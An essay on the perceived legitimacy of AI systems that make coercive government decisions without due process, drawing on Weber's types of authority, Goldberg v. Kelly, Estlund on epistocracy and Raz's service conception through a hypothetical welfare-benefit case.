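# Would people accept an AI's authority for its wisdom alone? Perceived legitimacy without due process

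## What it means to accept an AI's authority

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. Social scientists have studied this belief for more than a century, mostly in relation to governments, courts and police forces. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may judge cases more accurately than the officials it replaces, yet offer no hearing, reasons or appeal and leave no official accountable for its decisions. People might accept its decisions as rightful because they think it wise, or they might think it wise and still deny that it has the right to decide.

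### A family loses its benefit

Suppose a welfare agency lets an AI system decide who is eligible for a public benefit. According to published audits, 99 of every 100 payments the system stops were going to households that did not qualify. If it stops 100,000 payments a year, 1,000 households lose money they were entitled to. A family that lives on the benefit receives a short message saying, without giving reasons, that the benefit has ended and that the family must return the previous month's money. Nobody will hear the family's side before or after the decision, no tribunal will review it, and no official will answer for it. The family cannot find out whether the decision was a mistake.

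The decision is coercive because the family cannot decline it, as they could an app's advice to spend less. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) similarly describes governing authority as the authority to make decisions that bind everyone, to carry them out with resources taken from the community's members, and to use force as a last resort. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents sued after officials stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments. The U.S. Supreme Court held that qualified people have a legal entitlement to welfare, so the state cannot treat it as a privilege to withdraw at will. The justices thus rejected the argument that a state forces nobody to do anything when it merely stops a payment.

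*Critical Responsiveness* (2025) distinguishes why people put up with others' power over them from whether they should. Whether the agency has the right to stop the payment is a question of normative legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy concerns only what people believe, so a regime can have a lot of it without deserving any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) credits the sociologist Max Weber with the most influential version of this descriptive concept. Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief in its legitimacy, based on tradition, enacted law or a leader's extraordinary gifts, and that this belief makes for a more stable order than self-interest or habit does. The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber left out people's views about what would justify power in general. The family may have no objection to this particular message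 and still believe that nobody should lose an income without a hearing, which a researcher who asks only about the message would miss.

Due process is the law's name for the protections that a state owes a person before or after acting against them. In *Goldberg* the U.S. Supreme Court spelled out what welfare recipients must have before their payments stop:

- notice in good time, with the reasons in detail
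- a chance to put their case orally to the person who decides
- a chance to confront and question the witnesses against them
- permission to bring a lawyer
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them
- an impartial decider who took no part in the original determination

The family in the example has none of these protections, except possibly an impartial decider. It has less protection than New York was already offering when the city lost the case. New York gave recipients a letter with reasons, seven days' warning, a talk with a caseworker and a written appeal to a higher official. After the payments stopped, they could have a full hearing and then go to court. The justices found this inadequate because recipients could not appear in person before the official who decided, or question the witnesses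 against them, until then. Procedural accountability, a broader notion than due process, covers all these protections and also requires a person or body that has to answer for the decision.

The justices argued mainly from the risk of mistakes. They said the early hearing had one function, to protect recipients from losing benefits by mistake, and stressed that such a mistake deprives an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing until each had had a hearing. Black's argument is stronger if only one in a hundred of a system's decisions to stop benefits is wrong. People who still object to such a system may doubt the error rate, think one household in a hundred is too many, or want something from a hearing besides a correct result. Psychologists have studied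 one such thing, which they call voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker whether or not it changes the outcome.

### Who decides, how, and how well

Political scientists developed terms for these different grounds of acceptance, largely in debates about the European Union. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, separates input legitimacy, which comes from government by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from effective government for the people. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy for what happens between input and output. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

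In the benefit case, input concerns who chose the decider. Voters elected the legislature that wrote the benefit rules, but not the AI system. The legal scholar Christoph Engel explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that under German constitutional law, officials may interfere with freedom or property only under a statute, and they must owe their posts to a chain of decisions that leads back to Parliament. Private bodies may sometimes exercise state power because of their superior expertise, but the state must explicitly justify each exception.

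Throughput concerns how the system decides. The system may have efficacy, if it runs its process competently, and its published error rate gives it a little transparency, but it fails on accountability. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, notes that open information isn't enough for accountability. A specific forum must also scrutinise the decider, as the European Parliament scrutinises European commissioners. Output concerns how well the system performs, and here it makes one wrong stop in a hundred.

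The central question about an AI system's authority is whether people will accept output in place of throughput. Neither Scharpf nor Schmidt gives much reason to expect that they will. Scharpf allows for trade-offs but denies that strength on one dimension can fully make up for weakness on another. Even independent central banks, which come about as close to rule by experts as democracies get, work under legislation that sets their purposes, and elected majorities can take their independence away. For Schmidt, good results can compensate for weak participation but not for oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased procedure, which damages legitimacy however good the results are. Her main example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, including its work on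 enlarging the Union.

Nepotism is a poor model for the benefit case, though, because the AI system has no relatives to favour. Schmidt's theory doesn't settle whether people would see a missing hearing as oppression or hardly notice it. Schmidt also assumes that Europeans have come to accept the Union as an authority and asks how its conduct affects that acceptance, whereas an AI system would first have to gain acceptance. The two theorists also define output differently. Scharpf includes courts and constitutional rights in output because they keep government working for the common good, so a state without appeals has poorer output almost by definition. Accuracy and procedure can be treated as separate and competing only under Schmidt's definition, where output means results.

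Scharpf also argues that a government needs stronger justification the more its decisions hurt the people subject to them. In his view, this explains why Europeans raised so few objections to European institutions for decades, since the policies seldom touched anything they cared about deeply. Machines have long given orders to the public. Engel mentions traffic lights, which replaced policemen, and the software that selects tax returns for audit. But a red light delays a driver by a minute, so drivers' patience with it is weak evidence of how a family would regard a machine that stops its income.

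Engel argues that the legitimacy of a decision depends on the technology that produced it. AI changes how well a government can solve problems and, separately, how people see the government, and these two effects can diverge. For example, Engel observes that nobody can look inside either a human official's brain or a language model, but people have thousands of years of practice in dealing with human deciders and almost none with models. On this view, an official and a model that are equally opaque and have equal error rates could still differ in perceived legitimacy.

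Engel also calls legitimacy in practice "essentially a matter of beliefs". Voters cannot check how much influence they have, and they often don't notice good or bad government, so performance does not translate directly into perceived legitimacy. The benefit case therefore makes a large assumption when it treats the low error rate as known. An agency would have to get the number to the public, and the public would have to believe it. In this conceptual paper, Engel argues that AI may raise or lower legitimacy depending on how governments use it and how they explain what they do.

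### Four responses that look like acceptance

Engel then says that legitimacy is essentially a matter of trust. Many researchers write this way, which hides a difference that matters a great deal for AI. People who "accept" the decision in the benefit case may be doing any of four things.

| Response | What the family might think | Sample questionnaire item |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking the decision rightful | "It was theirs to decide, so we owe the money." | "The system has the right to decide this, whether or not I agree with the result." |
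| Complying | "If we don't pay, they'll take it anyway." | "I would return the money by the deadline." |
| Trusting the system's accuracy | "It's probably right that we earn too much." | "The system is usually right about who qualifies." |
| Preferring it to an alternative | "At least it isn't the caseworker who sneered at us." | "I would rather have this system decide than a caseworker." |

Philosophers distinguish trust from belief in a right to rule. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, and a practical authority gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient good reason to think she is ill, but it doesn't oblige her to have the operation. Most theorists add that a practical authority's directives bind because of their source, whatever their content, so a taxpayer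 can think a tax foolish and still feel obliged to pay it. The family could be quite sure that the AI system had their income right and still think that a machine had no right to cut them off. Researchers can measure trust without a questionnaire by recording how far people shift their own estimates after they see the system's, but even a large shift doesn't show whether people think the system has a right to rule.

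Compliance is easier to observe than belief, because the family either repays the money or doesn't, but it is harder to interpret. The family may pay out of fear or habit, or it may think the order entirely rightful but fail to pay because it has already spent the money. According to Scharpf, a belief in legitimacy makes people feel bound to comply against their own interests even where they could easily escape punishment. A repayment that nobody would check is therefore much better evidence of that belief than one made under threat of bailiffs. Engel, like many researchers on policing and courts, thinks that people's experience of fair treatment by officials does more than anything else to produce this willing compliance.

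Whether people prefer an AI depends on what they are comparing it with. A family that remembers a contemptuous caseworker may choose an AI over that caseworker, but might still choose a polite caseworker over the AI. Similarly, if a survey finds that most people prefer AI to politicians, the result may reflect their low opinion of politicians.

Even when real money is at stake, people's behaviour can be misleading about why they want a say, as a laboratory experiment by Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale shows. Participants earned an income at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which by default was donated to an organisation picked at random from a list of ten. They could pay a little of their earnings to switch to a vote, and the experimenters varied how much each vote counted: the winner took everything, the three most popular organisations shared the money, or every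 organisation received a share in proportion to its votes. The more influence participants had, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that the others would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable, and the experimenters concluded that participants were buying influence to steer the money rather than for the sake of taking part. Families who demand an appeal against the AI system may likewise care about the hearing, or they may just care about getting the benefit back, a concern researchers call outcome favourability.

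### Vignettes and conjoint choices

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to try to separate these motives. One is the vignette experiment, in which participants read randomly assigned versions of a short case and answer questions about it. One person might read that a caseworker stopped the family's benefit, another that an AI system did. Half of each group might read that the family can appeal. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in their average answers shows the effect of the detail that changed. The researcher can also hold the outcome fixed, so that every participant judges a family that lost its benefit.

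A conjoint experiment varies more features at once. Participants see two benefit systems side by side and pick one, then do the same with several new pairs. The experiment randomly sets each system's decider, error rate, explanation and right of appeal. If systems with a right of appeal win 62 per cent of their comparisons and systems without one win 38 per cent, the right of appeal raises a system's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points, averaged over the other features. If cutting the error rate from five per cent to one raises that chance by 12 points, the right of appeal has twice the effect of that gain in accuracy.

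Weights like these do not yet show whether output can replace throughput. Accuracy might add the same amount to a system's appeal to participants whether or not it allows a challenge. A very accurate system could then appeal to them as much as a fairer but less accurate one, though they would still value the right to challenge it. Alternatively, the right to challenge might matter less as accuracy rises, which would mean that people saw less need for procedure in more accurate systems. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to vary accuracy and procedure in the same experiment and test whether the weight of one depends on the level of the other.

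Both methods make the AI system easier to accept, because participants tend to take the printed error rate as given, while a real family would have to be persuaded of it. Participants also lose nothing when the imaginary payment stops. The conjoint design has a further weakness as a measure of legitimacy, because participants must choose one of two systems even if they think neither has any right to cut off a family's income. The researcher therefore has to ask about that right separately, after the choice.

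## Weber on charisma, and whether a machine could have it

People may have different reasons for saying that an AI system has the right to stop a family's benefit, and some of those reasons are likely to last longer than others. Weber (1922) drew up the classic list of such reasons in the first part of *Economy and Society*, translated into English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He named three grounds on which people believe they owe an authority obedience: enacted law, tradition and charisma. An AI system that offers no procedures has a weak claim to the first two.

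### Three grounds of obedience

Under legal-rational authority, people believe that enacted rules are valid and that those who hold office under them have the right to give orders. They owe obedience to the law, and to an official only within the powers of the office. A tax inspector can demand a shopkeeper's accounts but cannot tell him what to sell. Under traditional authority, people believe in the sanctity of an order that has "always existed". They owe obedience to the chief in person, out of loyalty. Custom limits his power, but within those limits he can grant or refuse favours as he likes. Under charismatic authority, people obey a leader because they trust in his revelation, heroism or exemplary character. Weber offers these as pure types and expects real governments to mix them.

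In all three, obedience means treating the order itself as the reason to act, whatever one thinks of its content. Weber therefore does not count all influence as authority. Someone who is attractive, good at sport or good at arguing has influence for that reason, but nobody owes that person obedience. An AI system whose advice people follow because it is usually right has the same kind of influence.

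The system in the benefit case does not fit legal-rational authority well. In Weber's description, each office is supervised by a higher one that hears complaints and appeals, officials put their decisions in writing, and rules set out when they may use compulsion. The AI system leaves the family nowhere to complain. The family might still pay because a statute stands behind the agency, but then it would be obeying the statute, not deferring to the system's wisdom. Traditional authority does not fit either, since AI deciders are so new. Of the three types, only charismatic authority does without rules and appeals from the start.

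### Signs, success and a duty to believe

Weber took the word charisma, "gift of grace", from the vocabulary of early Christianity. He defined it as a quality that sets a person apart, so that others treat him as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. His examples include prophets, war heroes and leaders in the hunt, but also people with a reputation for wisdom in healing or in law. The definition depends only on how followers regard the leader, whether or not the powers are real. Weber lists Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler.

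Followers give this recognition freely, in response to some sign or proof, which was originally always a miracle. Weber denies that charismatic leaders therefore rule by consent. No prophet thought his gift depended on the crowd's opinion of him. The people he called had a duty to recognise the gift, and elected kings and war leaders treated people who ignored them as failing in that duty. A follower thus believes that he ought to obey and that people who refuse are in the wrong, which makes charisma a form of perceived legitimacy and not just enthusiasm.

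The leader has to keep proving his charisma. If he fails for long, and above all if his followers stop benefiting, his authority is likely to disappear. Weber cites the Chinese monarch, who had to do public penance after a defeat, a drought, a flood or a bad omen in the sky, and might even have to abdicate. Such misfortunes showed that he lacked the virtue of a true Son of Heaven.

Pure charisma is also incompatible with settled procedure. The leader has disciples instead of officials, and he calls them to particular tasks without giving them a career, a salary or defined powers. He judges each case afresh, without a code or precedent, and his followers originally took such judgments for divine revelations. If two leaders claim the same gift, only a contest can settle the matter, because only one can be right. A right of appeal would make no sense in such a group, because nobody ranks above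 the leader to hear the appeal, and there is no rule he could have misapplied.

### What happens when the leader is gone

Charismatic authority in its pure form exists only while it is coming into being. To last, it has to turn into tradition, law or a mixture of the two. Weber calls this process routinization and traces it to the interests of the people around the leader. Followers want their community to continue. The leader's staff want this even more, because they have been living on gifts and booty, cut off from ordinary family life, and would like a secure position and a regular income. They set entrance tests for newcomers, turn missions into permanent posts and replace voluntary gifts with taxes or fixed contributions.

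These interests become evident when the leader disappears and the group must find another. Weber describes six ways to find a successor, and most have a plausible counterpart when one AI model replaces another.

| How the group finds a successor | Weber's example | Possible counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| It searches for someone who shows the right signs | The child who becomes the new Dalai Lama | Engineers test candidate models against fixed criteria |
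| It uses an oracle, lots or a similar technique | Saul, whom a war oracle is said to have chosen | An agency runs a public trial under rules announced beforehand |
| The leader names a successor | Early Roman magistrates | The old model selects or trains the new one |
| The leader's staff name one and the community recognises him | Bishops and the Pope under the original system | The developer announces a new model and the public accepts it |
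| The gift passes down by blood | Indian castes | A new version inherits the old one's name |
| A ritual transfers the gift | The anointing of priests and kings | A government certifies the system in a formal act |

How a group chooses a charismatic leader's successor changes what people believe in. If the group looks for certain signs, a tradition grows up around those signs. If it casts lots, the new leader's legitimacy depends on the legitimacy of the lottery. When the leader's staff name a successor, they at first believe they are identifying the one right person, so a minority may be right, and a wrong choice is an offence that requires atonement. In time, a formality such as a coronation confers the right to rule by itself. Weber traces modern elections to selection by the staff. Under hereditary succession, the ruler may have no personal gifts at all.

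Ritual transfer can produce what Weber calls charisma of office, in which the extraordinary quality belongs to a position and passes to whoever fills it. The Catholic priesthood is Weber's main case. At first only martyrs and ascetics could absolve people of mortal sin, because of their personal qualities. Later any bishop or priest could do so by virtue of the office. Swatos adds in the encyclopedia entry *Routinization* that the office lends sanctity to the occupant's acts, generally without regard to his moral character. Heretical movements from the Donatists to the Puritans fought over this. The Donatists refused to separate a priest's powers from his personal worthiness, and the Quakers called a preacher who relied on his office a "hireling".

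### Prophet, oracle or clerk

Charisma describes some features of the benefit case well. Someone who believed the AI system had extraordinary gifts would have no more reason to want a hearing than a disciple has to cross-examine a prophet. The published error rate would serve as the miracle, and each year's audit would supply the continuing proof that charisma requires. If its results became bad, the system would lose its standing, and it would have no statute or custom of its own to support it.

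Smith (2013), in *Charisma disenchanted*, argues that for Weber, charismatic authority is a social status that comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's personal magnetism. Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, goes further and finds passages in which charisma resides in institutions, rituals of investiture and types of role. Circumstances activate it, as when a drought sends people to the magician or an attack makes them look for a warlord. If Smith and Barisione are right, a machine without personal magnetism can have charisma as long as it occupies the right position at the right time and people treat it as extraordinary. A government overwhelmed by fraud, for example, might turn to an AI system much as a village turned to its magician. Barisione concedes, though, that Weber himself considered "pure" charisma personal in origin.

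The lack of a person is therefore an obstacle only on the older reading. A more serious difficulty is that the AI system has no mission. A charismatic leader makes new demands on people, often against the existing law. Weber quotes Jesus to sum up this attitude, "It is written …, but I say unto you …". The benefit system, like a clerk, applies a legislature's eligibility rules to everyone in the same way. Weber praises bureaucracy for its precision, stability and calculable results, describes the ideal official as working without hatred or passion, and compares the spread of bureaucratic control to the dominance of precision machinery in mass production. He also places charisma outside everyday life and expects it to give way to routine once a leader controls large numbers of people, whereas a system that stops 100,000 payments a year already does highly routine work.

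It is also unclear who would be devoted to such a system. Weber describes recognition as complete personal devotion that grows out of enthusiasm, or of despair and hope. A family that has just lost its income is unlikely to feel this, but the agency's staff are more likely to. Weber notes that a ruler who can count on his staff, and whose subjects are helpless, may drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects, while the staff's reasons for obeying still shape the whole regime. Caseworkers who revered the system's judgment could carry out its orders faithfully, whether or not the families considered it legitimate.

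Finally, an AI system has an operator. A prophet chooses his disciples and no one can dismiss him, whereas an agency buys its AI system and can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. In Albania, a human government appointed an AI system as a minister in 2025. People who admire the system's decisions may well transfer their admiration to the company that built it or the politician who introduced it, and see the system as evidence of someone else's gift.

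The oracle is probably the closest match to an AI in Weber's text. Oracles can impose obligations and pick kings without giving reasons, and nobody has to love them. People who accept an oracle's choice believe in a technique, perhaps as firmly as disciples believe in a prophet, but they can also ask who keeps the oracle and whether the keepers have tampered with it.

### How people talk about algorithms

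Some people speak of AI as though it had supernatural powers. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected 181 tweets containing the title phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. In 54 of them, people said in general terms that the algorithm had blessed them or others. Another 33 were about luck in gig work, 31 about the success or failure of something the writer had posted online, and 19 about the quality of recommendations. Fifteen used explicitly religious language, such as references to altars or "algorithm gods". The rest were complaints, allusions to science fiction and mixtures of the types. In the best-known tweet, from March 2018, the Twitter executive Keith Coleman reported hearing a Lyft driver say that the day had gone well because the algorithm had blessed him.

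Singler suggests that drivers may see the algorithm as an agent with intentions because they cannot see how it hands out jobs. The tweets also contain folk theories of how to win its favour, whether through luck, prayer, virtue, money or, in one case, a deal with the devil. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, takes the phrase as evidence that people see AI as quasi-magical. In a few places, people do so in earnest. Singler describes the Turing Church, a movement whose leading figure, Giulio Prisco, expects humanity to build gods as well as to find and become them.

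The tweets are thin evidence of charismatic authority. Singler stresses that the collection is small and many tweets are parody or metaphor, though jokes can feed into real belief. More importantly, drivers can be grateful for a good day's fares without believing that they must accept a bad day's. They resemble subjects hoping for a chief's favour more than disciples who have recognised a duty. Singler also looked for people who said that the algorithm had cursed them and found seven. People seem to talk of blessings mainly when outcomes favour them, whereas an authority that stops people's benefits needs them to accept outcomes they dislike.

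*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) examines how researchers and journalists talk about AI. It starts from another of Weber's ideas, disenchantment, the belief that no mysterious forces govern the world and that people can in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, is pure calculation, yet leading researchers have called it magic or alchemy because it works better than they can explain. Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" to describe talk that combines calculation with magic, crediting a system with superhuman accuracy while treating its workings as beyond understanding. They cite the reaction to AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of its moves was so strange that a reporter wrote of machine genius and Lee said he was speechless.

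If such talk reflects what people believe, a system could gain standing by not giving reasons, because people might take its silence for depth where they would take an official's for arrogance. Campolo and Crawford worry mainly that if nobody can understand a system, its makers can say they could not have known what it would do, and so escape responsibility. One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, in which a model correctly inferred men's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces 81 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not fully explain the result. Campolo and Crawford think the impressive figure took the place of an explanation and distracted from whether anyone should make such judgments at all.

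Campolo and Crawford think that enchanted talk blurs the difference between accuracy and the right to judge. They support this by interpreting selected statements and cases, and do not measure how many people are enchanted or what those people would tolerate. People can also be awed by a program's move in Go without being committed to obeying the program. Morgan Ames, whose work Campolo and Crawford mention, has applied Weber's concept of charisma directly to technology. Weber's prophets upset the existing social order, whereas Ames argues that charismatic technologies help preserve it while promising to solve social problems. A machine with this kind of charisma would therefore be useful to a government already in power.

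### The doctor's orders

Charisma may be the wrong category for AI. Most people who think an AI system is wise presumably see it as an expert, and Weber has no separate type of authority for experts. He describes bureaucracy as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge" and observes that a trained permanent official usually gets his way against a minister who is not a specialist. This knowledge explains why officials are efficient and powerful, but the public still obeys them because of the law.

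The American sociologist Talcott Parsons raised the objection in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, which he edited and helped to translate. Parsons thought Weber had run together two kinds of competence. A company treasurer is competent to sign large cheques because the rules give him the power, and he need not be any better at signing than the bank clerk who cashes them. A physician is competent because he has knowledge and skill. Patients cannot check a doctor's advice in detail, and they follow it because they believe the doctor has this skill and will use it for their benefit. Degrees and licences support the belief, so the doctor's position doesn't depend only on personal impressions. Parsons added that professionals tend to organise themselves as a company of equals, as in universities, rather than as a chain of command.

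Later sociologists tried to fill the gap with a fourth type, often called value-rational authority. People under it obey because they are committed to a value that the profession serves, such as health or scientific truth.

The doctor is a much better model than the prophet for an AI system that gives medical or financial advice. The system draws on more knowledge than its users have, they cannot follow its reasoning in detail, and an institution can test and license it. But the comparison fails in the benefit case once the decision becomes coercive. Parsons stresses that the physician has no coercive powers and depends entirely on the patient's voluntary consent. Where a doctor can have someone detained in hospital, the power comes from a statute. The family also has no reason to think that the system is using its skill for their benefit, since it is there to protect public money from people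 who do not qualify.

Value-rational authority is a slightly better fit for the system. A person who cared deeply about honest use of public funds might feel bound by an accurate decision that went against him. But his loyalty would be to the principle, and he would have good reason to want some check that the system was following it. Expertise may therefore explain why people would want an agency to consult the system, but not why they would think it had the right to take their money.

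### What a failure, a new model or a sale would do

Each ground of acceptance leads to different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one feature of a system and measuring whether people believe more or less strongly in its right to decide.

Suppose newspapers report that the benefit system has cut off a plainly eligible widow, while audits still show that one in a hundred of its decisions to stop payments is wrong. People who merely trust the system's accuracy should hardly change their minds, because they already expected some mistakes. People who see it as part of a legal order will probably want someone to correct the error, and may think no worse of the order if someone does. The news should do the most damage among people who credit the system with an extraordinary gift, and it proves wrong anyone who thought the system infallible. But Weber's leaders lose their authority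 after long failure, so charismatic acceptance should survive one bad case but not several. As the Chinese example suggests, people may demand penance in the meantime. A machine cannot do penance convincingly, so its operator will have to, and this will remind people that someone operates the system.

A new model raises the problem of succession. Developers can keep an old model running, so death does not force a succession as it does with human leaders, but they release new models every few months. If people revere a particular model for what it has done, its replacement should have to earn their acceptance for itself, even if it scores better in tests. If acceptance carries over at once with the name, it is attached to something like an office or a dynasty. People who accept the system on legal grounds should care only whether the agency followed its own rules when replacing it. An experimenter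 could tell participants that an untried successor has replaced a system with a ten-year record, give both the same predicted accuracy, and ask about each one's right to decide.

If the agency then sold the system, unchanged, to a private company that went on issuing the decisions, people who attribute wisdom to the machine itself would have no reason to object. Those who thought they were obeying the law should object strongly, because the buyer would hold no public office. Those who saw the system as a kind of doctor might also object, because the new owner might not use the system's skill for their benefit. A fall in acceptance after the sale would therefore be strong evidence against pure charisma, but a researcher would still have to ask whether people doubted the company's motives or its right to make the decisions.

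Routinization implies that an AI system accepted for its results alone should acquire procedures before long, because the people who depend on it need them. Developers and officials will want criteria for approving new versions, records of past decisions, a fixed budget and secure jobs. If two systems disagree about the same family, people will want rules about which one prevails. But the first procedures would serve the staff and settle the succession, and they need not include a hearing for the family. Weber describes staff who turn their posts into property and pass them to their heirs, and a contractor with a permanent right to run a benefit system would be in a similar position. Parsons, reading Weber, thought that charismatic movements were more likely to settle into tradition than into law. In that case, people would keep accepting the system's decisions out of habit after they had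 stopped thinking it wise, and they might never gain the right of appeal, which belongs to Weber's legal type.

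## Does knowing better give a right to command?

Weber had no separate type of authority for experts, but philosophers since Plato have debated whether knowledge can give someone a right to rule. In the *Republic*, Plato imagines a city that philosophers govern because they understand what is good for it. The political philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, calls rule by the wise "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge, and states the case for it in three premises:

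1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone reached them.
2. A few people know these standards better than everyone else does.
3. Their better knowledge entitles them to rule.

In the benefit case, there is a right answer about whether a household qualifies, the AI system finds it more reliably than anyone else, and so the system should decide.

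Estlund thinks the first two premises are hard to deny, though many opponents of epistocracy attack them. Anyone who believes that sex discrimination is unjust already accepts the first. The second requires only that some people judge better than others, which is compatible with their being fallible and with everyone deserving equal respect. Socrates thought the wise had a special claim to rule, and avoided endorsing epistocracy only by denying that anyone was wise enough.

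Aristotle objected that even the wisest person would decide better with help. Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* illustrates this with a standardised test, on which the best student would score lower alone than the best few would together. But Aristotle made an exception for someone so superior that consulting others would gain nothing, and thought such a person ought to rule. A sufficiently capable AI system might fit this exception better than any human has. John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in which everyone could vote but educated people had extra votes. Arguments from competence are also hard to limit to humans. Slater's *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025) examines an argument for replacing general parliaments with single-issue legislatures, and concludes that the argument, if it worked, would also support decision-making by advanced AI.

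### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund rejects the third premise. He calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Like Parsons, he points out that doctors depend on their patients' consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone is enough.

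In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws, which would fill the gap between knowing better and having a right to command. Under this principle, whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether they were correct. If they were powerful enough, only they would need to decide whether they were correct. Estlund thinks the argument is no better when applied to economists.

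He does accept that some bosses are legitimate, but only if their rule has a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A qualified view can be mistaken, so atheists' objections to Catholic rule count even if the pope does know God's will. Crazy or vicious objections don't count, so nobody can veto an arrangement because it fails to make him king or gives too much power to the fairies. Presumably a family could not veto the benefit system just because it wanted money it knew it was not entitled to.

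Estlund conjectures that no claim that some citizens are politically wiser than others could meet this condition. Even education might come with hidden defects. If educated people were more racist than others, for example, their racism might cancel out the benefits of their schooling. A person can reasonably suspect such a defect before anyone has measured it. Similarly, the benefit system's wrong decisions might fall mostly on migrants with irregular wages, and its overall error rate would not show this.

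Estlund's argument seems weaker for simple factual questions. After years of public audits, it might be unreasonable to deny that a system can determine whether a household earns less than the limit, but people could still reasonably doubt its judgments about whether a parent is neglecting a child, because they disagree about what neglect is. Even an undisputed record of accuracy might not be enough to give the system authority, since Estlund treats general acceptability as necessary for expertise to justify power but does not say it is sufficient.

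Thomas Mulligan replies that Estlund's condition would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, and that it needs a better definition of a reasonable objection. Estlund holds that epistocracy, unlike majority rule, formally and permanently subjects some people to certain others. This distinction is hard to apply to an AI decider, which need not rank any citizen above another but might leave all of them permanently subject to a machine and to the people who maintain it.

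Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the objection does not block every form of epistocracy. The people who know best need not be a permanent elite, since they might know best only about a narrow range of decisions and for a limited time. An AI system that checked incomes under a one-year mandate would be a modest epistocrat of this kind. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents Jason Brennan's reply that incompetence can disqualify people from having power, even if competence does not entitle anyone to it. On that view, a family could object to a caseworker who often got cases wrong. But disqualifying the caseworker would not by itself give the AI system a right to take over.

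### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory that looks much more favourable to a wise machine. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how it could be right for one person to subject his will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities help people do what they already have reason to do. It has three main parts:

- **Dependence thesis:** an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.
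- **Normal justification thesis:** an authority's claim over a person is normally justified if he is likely to act on those reasons better by treating its orders as binding than by working out for himself what to do.
- **Pre-emption thesis:** its orders replace the person's own weighing of those reasons, and are not just one more reason to put on the scales.

*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies this theory to government by AI. The theory might favour the benefit system. Suppose the system orders 100 families to repay money, and 99 of them owe it. The rules are complicated, and a family judging its own case would be right four times in five. If all 100 obey, one repays money it did not owe, whereas about 20 do the wrong thing if each family acts on its own judgment. A family that obeys only when it agrees is still acting on its own judgment,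 so it gains nothing from the system's accuracy.

Danaher (2016) reports in *The Threat of Algocracy* that being a top-ranked player could be a disadvantage in chess teams of humans and computers, because these players were too inclined to second-guess the machine.

Raz's three theses don't require an election, a hearing or a human decider. But his theory compares the authority's judgment with each person's own, so the same system can have authority over one family and not over its neighbour. A family whose payslips prove that it qualifies knows better than a system that has the wrong figures. People who reason like Raz therefore have grounds to want a hearing, because it may reveal such evidence. They would have less reason to want one if hearings corrected hardly any mistakes.

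Raz's independence condition sets another limit. On some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A program that chose better spouses than people choose for themselves would still have no authority over whom they married. Families have no similar claim to decide their own eligibility for public money. They might have such a claim over their choice of career if the system made the money conditional on following a career it chose for them.

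Raz has also stressed that passing the normal justification test is not enough for authority. *The Service Conception* considers whether people must also have reliable grounds to believe that the authority meets Raz's conditions. If so, an accurate system would not qualify when people lacked reliable grounds to believe it was accurate. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), legal authority always depends on a rule of a particular legal system that confers the power, so accuracy alone could not give a machine legal authority.

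Stephen Darwall, quoted in *Political Authority and Expertise*, objects that nobody can give pre-emptive orders without the standing to hold people accountable for disobeying. An investor who ignores a brilliant financial adviser may be foolish, but he does the adviser no wrong. Here the person who receives the order answers to the one who gives it, which is the reverse of procedural accountability. A defender of Raz could reply that the family already has a duty to the public to return money it was not entitled to, and that the system merely identifies who has this duty. This reply justifies the order to repay better than it justifies the penalties. Estlund separates the power to create a duty from the right to enforce it, so the agency might not be entitled to seize the family's property even if the family ought to obey the system.

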